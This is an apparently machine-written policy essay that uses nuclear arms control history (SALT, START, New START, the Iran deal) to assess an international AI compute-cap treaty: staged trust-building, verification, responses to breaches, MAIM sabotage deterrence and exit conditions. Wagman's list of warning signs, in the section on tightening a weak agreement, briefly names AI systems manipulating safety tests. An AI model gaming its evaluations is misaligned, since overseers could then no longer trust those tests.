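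The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range forces and added a dozen kinds of inspection. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads per country and let inspectors count the warheads on an individual missile. The two countries also told each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, and NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications.

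| Agreement | Years since the previous one | What had changed politically |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | – | The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders |
| SALT and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | 9 | The Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 14 | Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 1 | Gorbachev had stopped insisting that a deal also restrict American missile defence |
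| START, 1991 | 4 | The Cold War had ended |
| New START, 2010 | 19 | START had expired, and both presidents wanted better relations |

### Did each stage lead to the next?

Politics explains when the Soviet Union accepted inspections much better than the earlier agreements do. It went on refusing them for 14 years after 1972, longer than we would expect if successful monitoring naturally led to closer monitoring. SALT II, signed in 1979, never took effect, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 1983. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and accepted compulsory inspections 18 months later. He wanted to spend less on the armed forces, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had shown him how much harm secrecy could do.

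The earlier work still mattered once politics changed. Negotiators had already agreed on definitions of a launcher and had years of practice discussing suspected violations. The agency that the United States created for INF inspections later carried out inspections under START. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista also argues that decades of contact with Western scientists helped shape the ideas of Gorbachev's advisers. If so, the early contacts also helped cause the political change, though it is hard to say how much.

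Each side also learned from negotiating inspections how much access it could accept. American officials had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. When Moscow agreed in 1987, the Americans realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American bases and defence companies, and they reduced their demand.

All this took a long time. The two countries had about 32,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1963 and more than 60,000 in 1986.

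### What remains of New START

New START broke down in roughly the reverse order. According to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026), inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, although the two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and stopped sending most notifications, but said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

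President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined, saying he wanted a better treaty, and the White House wanted China involved. Reuters' *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister then said Russia would still stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused dialogue.

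In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the talks and made no commitments on arms control, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* adds that President Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, similar to the hotline with which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1963.

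The hotline between the United States and Russia still exists, because a government loses nothing by keeping it during a quarrel. Inspections and limits, which do far more to restrain an arms race, ended when relations were bad. Both countries can still count silos by satellite, but neither can send inspectors to check how many warheads are on a missile.

### Small steps and costly steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, set out a method for reducing tension between enemies in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession and invites the other to reply in kind, then makes the concession on schedule whatever the reply. It repeats this several times, choosing concessions the other side can see for itself, and makes larger ones if the other side responds. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself, so a rival who exploits the concessions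 gains little.

President Kennedy seemed to test the idea in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Test-ban talks were already under way, though, so it is unclear how much his announcement contributed. Gorbachev tried something similar in August 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. The pause lasted 18 months, but the United States kept testing. American officials dismissed the gesture as propaganda because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause.

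The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why such gestures often fail to convince anyone. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. An untrustworthy state also wants to look trustworthy, so its rival learns nothing from a step that both kinds of state would take. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy (all figures here are invented). If every state would accept a hotline, the rival's acceptance leaves the estimate at 50%. If 80% of trustworthy states but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would open all their data centres, the estimate rises to 80% when the rival opens its own.

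To be convincing, a step has to hurt a country that plans to cheat more than it hurts an honest one. In Gan's game, each country gets 1.0 from a race. If its rival trusts it enough to pause, an honest country gets 2.5, a gain of 1.5, and a cheat gets 3.2, a gain of 2.2. A step that makes both lose the same amount, such as a large payment, can't separate them, because any loss big enough to deter the cheat would also deter the honest country. Gorbachev's later moves would have hurt a cheat more. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A state that was planning an attack would have needed those tanks much more than one that wasn't.

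Each side would learn almost nothing about the other from a joint declaration on AI safety. They would learn more if each admitted inspectors to its largest data centres, but a government with a second, secret set of chips could also agree to this. Handing over chipmakers' complete sales records would be more convincing, because the records might reveal the location of a cheating state's hidden programme, while an honest state would lose only some commercial secrets.

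### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their treaty, modelled on how earlier confidence-building measures developed. They call it hypothetical and don't recommend it over other routes. They give no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next, so the tests below are only suggestions.

| Stage | What happens | Possible test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals, banks or elections with AI. Both countries start tracking chips. | Declared chips match sales records and satellite images |
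| 2 | They set up secure links between officials, report confidentially each year on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. | Neither side discovers a large run or data centre that the other failed to report |
| 3 | They negotiate the ban on large training runs, the inspections and the research restrictions, and test ways of checking what chips are doing. | Inspectors catch most of the violations that the host stages for them in trials |
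| 4 | The treaty takes effect. | The cap holds, and inspectors can keep up with new methods |
| 5 | Countries work on alignment, misuse, concentration of power and economic disruption. | Independent experts in rival countries agree that the problems are solved |
| 6 | They build superintelligence and keep the safety arrangements in place. | – |

If the process stalled in the fifth stage, the cap would stay in force, which Scher and colleagues would want if nobody had solved alignment. But a stall in any of the first three stages would leave no cap, and companies could keep training larger models while diplomats discussed the format of the annual reports. A government that didn't want a cap could prevent one by prolonging the talks.

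### Plan A's timetable

Plan A puts the strictest limit near the beginning. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, describes the scenario year by year. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and the parties stop all new training, though companies may keep running existing models. Each side's inspectors visit the other's data centres and install devices to confirm that nobody is training.

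Meanwhile, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s' worth of chips declare them. Within a year, the authorities have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800 H100s' worth. About 1% of chip sales can't be traced to an end user. Investigators find half of those chips by using satellite images to spot data centres. Both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

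This stage stops all training, which is crude but easier to check than a limit because any training is a violation. Inspectors don't have to work out how large each run is or whether several small runs add up to a forbidden one. The stage also gives negotiators a more useful default than the MIRI stages do. If they fail to agree on permanent rules, training stays stopped, so companies that want to resume have a reason to press for agreement.

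Training restarts in 2030, after each government has become confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. By then the parties have agreed to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe, publish nearly all AI research, let many countries reach the frontier, and make progress in ways they can reverse. They therefore prefer larger training runs to better algorithms, because governments can switch off data centres but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it.

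In the scenario, AI matches or surpasses the top human experts in every field by 2035, and the parties stop raising its capability. They resume in 2040, once they are confident that the best systems are aligned. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A long pause at this point would be harder to tolerate than one in 2029. AI would already be at the level of top experts, and Hamamoto notes that the world already has the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips by 2034, so if the agreement failed, the race would resume at a far faster pace than before.

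The technology could also cause delays. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists slow progress on verification among the plan's possible failures. The AI Futures Project expects that this would make the slowdown riskier and more expensive, but would still recommend it.

The largest obstacle is probably getting to 2029. In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and little else of importance happens before the deal. Kokotajlo tells Lawfare, which covers law and national security, that this may have been a mistake. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies seriously before it approaches China, because a working domestic system would make a deal more likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which build on American work. This is close to what Osgood recommended, and the concession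 would be large enough to matter in Kydd's account of trust. Opponents in Washington say the United States should accept no limits until China does. Kokotajlo thinks they misjudge the politics, since many Americans want AI regulated whatever China does.

### What happens while trust is growing

Suppose the first three MIRI stages took two years in all. Of the five gaps between the nuclear agreements, only the one between Stockholm and the INF Treaty was shorter. If each year frontier training compute kept growing fivefold and algorithms improved threefold, the largest runs would use 25 times as much compute by the end and, counting the better algorithms, would be effectively about 225 times as large. Companies would have built new businesses on the resulting models and would lobby to keep them. A cap that looked severe at the start of the talks would look far more severe by the end. The response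 window would also shrink as both countries accumulated chips.

Astral Codex Ten argues for finishing within a decade or two because moving slowly has other dangers. Agreements break down over time, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did when the United States left after barely two years. But the evidence is mixed, because START and its successor covered most of the period from 1994 to 2026, which would be ample time for Plan A.

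An easy first stage may also become the last. The 1963 test ban eased public alarm about radioactive fallout by moving nuclear tests underground, and pressure for a complete ban then faded. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, and negotiators didn't finish a ban on all tests until 1996. An AI hotline, or the incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026, could similarly reassure voters without slowing AI development.

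### Three ways to tighten a weak agreement

The parties could write later steps into the treaty, so that it tightened automatically. START did this by dividing its cuts into three phases over seven years. An AI treaty could set its first limit at 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, and lower it tenfold every year, reaching 10^24 after about two years and eight months. A government that wanted to stop the process would have to break the treaty or leave it, instead of refusing to sign the next treaty.

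But lowering a cap on training doesn't remove the models already trained under the higher limit, whereas destroying a missile ends the danger from it. If 5×10^26 FLOP is enough to build something uncontrollable, the treaty fails in its first year, however strict it becomes later. Companies would also have a reason to fit in one last large run before each reduction. Automatic steps are better suited to inspections. The parties could set a safe limit at once and begin by inspecting only sites with more than 10,000 chips, then extend inspections to smaller sites on fixed dates.

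Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that governments should agree on warning signs and negotiate "when to brake" instead of how fast AI may advance. Her signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, unusual surges in computing, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work.

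Governments that doubt the danger might sign such a treaty, because they would give up nothing unless the signs appeared. In the MIRI draft's milder version, a technical body tests models trained within the limits and uses the results to decide whether the limits should change. Responding to a sign in time would be difficult. Developers would produce most of the evidence, and a company that expected a pause would have reason to interpret its results in its own favor. If investigators and governments took six months to agree that a sign had appeared, effective compute would grow almost fourfold in that time.

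Negotiators could shorten disputes by changing the default outcome when the parties disagree. Under the Iran deal, any of several governments could restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025, and Russia and China could not veto the result, although they refused to recognise it. An AI treaty could likewise require a pause as soon as either side reported a warning sign, and allow work to resume only when both agreed. A country that was behind might then report false warning signs to catch up, so each pause would need a time limit or an independent review.

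The remaining option is to prepare early and impose the cap suddenly, when governments are ready. Scher and colleagues list work that could begin now, including locating AI chips, developing tamper-resistant monitoring devices, training inspectors and running trial inspections with satellite data. They also want officials to identify important milestones in AI development and decide in advance how to respond to them. None of this requires China's consent or slows any company.

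Private groups can do some of the work of building verification and trust. In 1986, when official negotiators had not agreed to any such monitoring, American scientists arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. They wanted to show that the sensors could detect secret explosions.

The history of nuclear arms control favours early preparation, because the breakthrough on inspections came suddenly after a long period in which official stages achieved little. Scott Alexander says the AI Futures Project published Plan A partly so that a plausible plan would exist when a crisis came. But a crisis might come too late to be useful, or frighten governments into racing harder. A sudden cap would also deny companies the years to adjust that gradual steps allow.

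Preparation can be combined with either kind of tightening, and it requires few enough resources to be worth doing even if no treaty follows. It is harder to choose the first binding step. A complete stop to new training, as in Plan A, requires more from politicians than a notification scheme, but inspectors can check it sooner and it prevents the growth that makes later stages harder.

### Does a pact need trust at all?

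Wagman thinks negotiators shouldn't wait for the United States and China to trust each other, because they won't. The two countries need only agree that neither would benefit from losing control of AI. Perfect verification is impossible, she says, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that each side gains more by complying. Alexander similarly describes Plan A as "trustless", meaning that each country should be better off under it even if the other is trying as hard as possible to cheat.

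The SALT agreements support this view. In 1972 each side had thousands of warheads aimed at the other, and neither relied on the other's word. In Gan's game, too, a selfish government complies if inspectors are quick enough and its rival can respond.

New START is harder to reconcile with it. The two countries had agreed on how to inspect each other, had done so for a decade, and still had reason to fear an arms race. They let the inspections lapse because they had fallen out over Ukraine and other matters. Inspection methods are of little use if one side stops admitting the inspectors. Governments also need some confidence in each other to keep going until the monitoring equipment works, or to treat an odd reading as a fault instead of an attack.

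Friedman makes a different objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that good verification doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A would let China catch up, which makes it attractive in Beijing but hard to accept in Washington. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Neither more inspectors nor more trust can resolve that dispute, since both governments might believe each other completely and still want different terms.

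Kokotajlo's model for Plan A is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. He tells Rodriguez and Cox that hundreds of officials in each government would be in constant contact, as they were when planning the war against Germany. The allies didn't trust each other then either, and Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets. But the two countries shared a visible enemy, and little more than three years after defeating it they were in a standoff over the Soviet blockade of Berlin. An AI pact would need both governments to stay worried about AI even if the cap worked and nothing went wrong for years.

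## What would happen after a breach, or if a country stayed out?

Governments need a range of responses because breaches vary in severity. If inspectors found that a French company had trained a model with 1.1×10^24 FLOP, just over the limit in the MIRI draft, and the company said it had counted the operations differently, governments could sensibly ask for an explanation. Such a request would be useless if China expelled the inspectors and began the largest training run in history. Governments should agree on most of the responses beforehand, because a country already accused of a breach will oppose any penalty that might apply to it.

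### Four different problems

The French case is a technical or disputed breach, which is normal under any detailed treaty. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded a 130-tonne limit on heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, by less than a tonne. It sent the excess abroad, and the 2015 nuclear deal stayed in force. Harsh penalties for small errors would mostly discourage governments from reporting them.

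The parties may disagree about whether a secret programme exists, and a government that has found one may not want to reveal how. American officials said they had known about Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow for years before President Obama announced it in September 2009.

If the United States or China openly exceeded the treaty's limits, other countries would know it but would have little time to act. By the MIRI draft's figures, 100,000 H100 chips at full speed could repeat Grok 4's training run in 60 days. Both countries also have nuclear weapons and economies that most others depend on.

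A country that never joined hasn't broken any promise, and inspectors have no right to enter it. The parties can only offer it reasons to join, withhold what it needs or interfere with its projects.

### What the other parties could do

| Response | Is the threat credible? | How fast does it work? | Would it drive states away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Yes, since it costs almost nothing | Days | No |
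| Special inspection | Only if the accused lets inspectors in | Days | Slightly, if many accusations prove false |
| Loss of benefits, such as access to other countries' AI | Yes against most countries, less so against the two leaders | Days to weeks | Yes, if used for minor breaches |
| Sanctions | Partly, because some trading partners will evade them | Months to years | Yes, if they also hurt bystanders |
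| Denial of chips and equipment | Yes, because it also protects the countries doing it | Years, if the target already has chips | It encourages them to build their own chip industries |
| Resumption of development by the others | Only if racing is better for them than waiting | Begins at once | It may end the treaty |
| Force | Against weak states | Hours to days, if it works | Yes, especially after a mistake |

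Under the MIRI draft, the response to a suspected breach starts with consultation. The accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. In five days, 2,400 H100s at full speed could finish a training run at the draft's limit. That delay is tolerable only because the limit is meant to be well below the level at which training becomes dangerous.

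If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. The IAEA has a similar power but has used it only twice, once in Romania, which had invited the inspection, and once in North Korea, which refused it. Under the MIRI draft, a country must open the suspected site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. But the accused country must approve the inspectors, so a government with something to hide could dispute the choice of inspectors unless it had accepted a list in advance.

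The executive council can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Only the United States and China sit on the council, and neither is likely to vote to punish itself, so these penalties mainly threaten other countries. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a 15-member council that decides by majority, without vetoes. That council could condemn the United States or China, which is a good reason to expect both to reject this version.

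Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would do little at first if its data centres were already full. Scher and colleagues mention faster methods that they left out of their draft. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several countries, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Either method would make a breach much less tempting, but it would also make a country that feared unfair accusations less willing to join.

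The remaining option is to resume development. In Gan's model, that threat deters a major power only if its rival would really rather race than wait. Resumption could be partial, with AI powers allowing themselves training runs as large as the cheat's but no larger, though matching a dangerous run may itself be dangerous. Three naval powers did something similar in 1938, when they raised their battleship limit without abandoning it.

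### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal used most of these responses. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kg. It also accepted much closer inspections. In return, the others lifted sanctions on its oil and banks in January 2016. The deal lengthened the response window. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months.

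The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worried that Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions if Iran cheated, so they wrote the "snapback" clause. Any other participant could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. The clause was set to expire in October 2025.

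The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump objected that the main restrictions would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to get around the American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods. The deal's snapback mechanism could reimpose sanctions on Iran, but the deal had no comparable penalty for the United States.

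Iran waited a year, then began breaking the limits in announced steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit. By April 2021 it had stopped the extra inspections and was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. It said it would reverse these steps if it got the promised sanctions relief. The steps gave Iran bargaining power, and no single one was serious enough to unite the other parties against it. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in about 12 days.

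The Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" mechanism that would restore every UN sanction on Iran at once. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that Washington had already left the deal. The Europeans could have used it but held back for years, because it was too severe for a small breach and would end a deal they still hoped to rescue.

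In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August, seven weeks before it was due to expire, and the UN sanctions returned in late September.

The clause stopped Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, as its drafters intended, but it did not reverse Iran's programme. The sanctions came back more than six years after the first deliberate breach, Russia and China refused to recognise them, and American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 the IAEA still couldn't verify where it was. Iran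 was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026.

An AI treaty could improve on snapback by restoring penalties in steps, perhaps stopping new chip deliveries after one violation and cutting off access to foreign models after another. The parties would have less reason to wait years before acting. The gap that the American withdrawal exposed would be much harder to fix, because no automatic penalty will restrain the United States unless other countries can make that penalty painful.

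Iran's breaches were also easier to undo than an AI developer's would be. Iran could have shipped its uranium abroad, as it had in 2015, though its engineers would still have known how to build better centrifuges. A government that deleted a forbidden model would still have what its researchers had learned, and could have hidden a copy.

### Permission to use force

Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions" when a party has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. The party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The target can be a party, a country that has left or one that never joined. The attacker doesn't need the council's permission, but except in an emergency it should first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

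The attacker must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and avoid unnecessary harm to civilians. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that saying so openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit them.

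The limits would be hard to enforce against a strong country. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. On a two-member council, it could presumably block any finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe if the data centre attacked is in China. A non-party has made no such promise, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence to justify force against it. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers don't think this allows a country to attack a computer project.

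Force might drive some states out of the treaty, but leaving wouldn't protect them from force. They might instead hide their projects or seek a nuclear-armed protector.

Iran's experience also suggests that sabotage usually only delays a programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A large data centre would be easier to destroy than a plant under a mountain, but the attack would have to come before the dangerous model existed, because copies of the model could survive the attack.

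### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang based a strategy on such threats in 2025. They predict that each great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could build superintelligence, because the winner might be able to disarm everyone else. Knowing this, none would make an all-out attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and in its simplest form it needs no treaty.

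Under MAIM, a country attacks a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction. The two governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would escalate, from covert sabotage up to missile strikes. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors.

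Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, object that the threat may not deter. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If those losses are equal, even a 10% chance of avoiding sabotage makes it worthwhile to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend heavily on protection, and that the rival's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That might slow the rival down, but their reply implies that it may keep going. A treaty could make the threat more effective by giving countries something to lose besides the project, such as chips and access to foreign AI.

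Governments might also misjudge how close a rival was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025, partly because it relied so much on better algorithms rather than more chips. The United States might attack after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or do nothing because it missed a new algorithm. Worse, each side might strike early because it expected the other to. The spying needed to prevent such mistakes could also help a country steal its rival's methods.

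Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing towards superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. They are right that a race would be dangerous anyway. But a policy of attacking first makes a false alarm more dangerous, so a government needs the inspections in place before it relies on the threat of attack.

Rivals may also have too little time to intervene. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies as a key assumption that rivals can detect some level of progress and intervene early enough to prevent smarter AI. David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the MIRI treaty, thinks autonomous research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and that governments could draw their line earlier if necessary. They say the line need not be exact, since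 nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if developers made them resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore discourage protection that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making AI systems more resilient so that a country can get through a crisis without attacking anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. A treaty can't fully satisfy both camps, because defences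 that protect a data centre from an unjustified attack also protect one used to break the treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison gives their argument little support, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat of covert sabotage against China or the United States is believable, but a threat of bombing is much less so. MAIM therefore adds most to a treaty when the response to a breach can stay covert and inspectors are still at work.

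### Could the United States and China control everyone else?

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the two countries could probably attract nearly every other state, and could suppress dangerous AI development in any that refused. The coalition would first offer access to AI infrastructure and help with security, then turn to sanctions if necessary. Parties may encourage one another to spy on non-parties, but no party has to do so.

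The version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would deny non-parties AI chips and the machines that make them. It would also require permission to sell non-parties other fairly modern chips, including the kinds in phones and many cars. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, most countries would be worse off staying out than joining.

Chips make the coalition's claim more plausible than for most technologies, but the two countries don't control the chip supply alone. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and South Korean firms make much of the necessary memory. The coalition would need cooperation from all three, and each could ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that countries with special leverage over AI might join the council.

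North Korea is a discouraging test of whether sanctions can enforce limits. Between 2006 and 2017 the United States and China repeatedly voted together for UN sanctions against it, and China accounted for nearly all its trade. North Korea still built an arsenal that outside experts estimate at around 50 warheads. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, so it never applied all the pressure it could. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

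The two powers have also overlooked violations when other interests mattered more to them. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998 and lifted most of them in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. After the United States left the Iran deal, Iran's oil exports collapsed, then recovered because Chinese refiners kept buying. A firm AI coalition would have to put enforcing the limits ahead of such interests for years, with China pressing Russia and the United States pressing its allies.

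Even a determined coalition would have to keep chip smuggling to a small scale. A non-party that smuggled in 3,000 H100s, worth less than $100 million at 2025 prices, could perform about 9×10^25 FLOP in a year at full speed. That is 90 times the MIRI draft's limit, though less than a fifth of Grok 4's training run. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same chips could match today's Grok 4 run after about a year and a half. The coalition could probably hold back countries with few chips and little expertise for several years. It would also have to slow algorithmic progress in roughly that period. Russia would be harder to hold back, because it has nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto and could offer to shelter other countries' projects, as the Soviet Union once sheltered Germany's military projects.

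## How should the cap be raised, tightened or ended?

Governments will want to know how a cap ends before they agree to it. A country asked to forgo better medicines and faster economic growth indefinitely may refuse, even if it would have accepted a five-year cap. But if negotiators set an end date, companies and armies can spend the last months of the cap buying chips and hiring researchers so that they can start racing as soon as it expires.

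The longer a cap lasts, the more dangerous that race becomes, unless the treaty also limits chips. Forethought analyses Plan A, which holds back algorithms from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. Under that plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. Forethought describes a sudden collapse of the deal, but a scheduled ending would leave the same chips in place.

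### How long states agree to be bound

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the American political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states often can't tell, when they sign a treaty, who will gain most from it. They therefore sign for a limited term, see how the treaty works and renegotiate. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany didn't want to give up the bomb permanently under an untried system. They compromised on an initial term of 25 years.

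In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the idea on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that states tended to choose limited terms when they faced more uncertainty. Because the future of AI is very uncertain, her research suggests that many governments would hesitate to sign a permanent cap. It doesn't show whether flexible treaties work better.

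States can also include an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend an obligation. Trade agreements include these clauses so that governments can raise tariffs when a surge in imports threatens an industry. They would work badly in an AI treaty. A government can lower a tariff again, but a country that suspended the cap for three months would keep the models it trained during that time.

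Finke surveyed the exit rules of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of the treaties specified what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Most of the rules cover a state that wants to leave while the problem still exists.

| Treaty | Term | Notice required to leave | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
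| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | 3 months | North Korea |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |

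Leaving out the exit clause wouldn't fully lock states in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may still be able to leave if circumstances essential to its consent change in a fundamental and unforeseen way. Finke gives one likely example, a non-party getting a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have.

### Conditions for raising the cap

States can agree on a condition that raises or lifts the cap once it is met. Finke calls this a relaxation condition and judges each candidate by four criteria, given here from most to least important. The first is accuracy, which means the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI will try to block it. The second is how much sovereignty states keep, including a way out if they change their minds about the danger. The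 third is verifiability, which means there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met. The last is whether the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the cap lasts until all agree to end it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
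| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | – | High | – | Medium |

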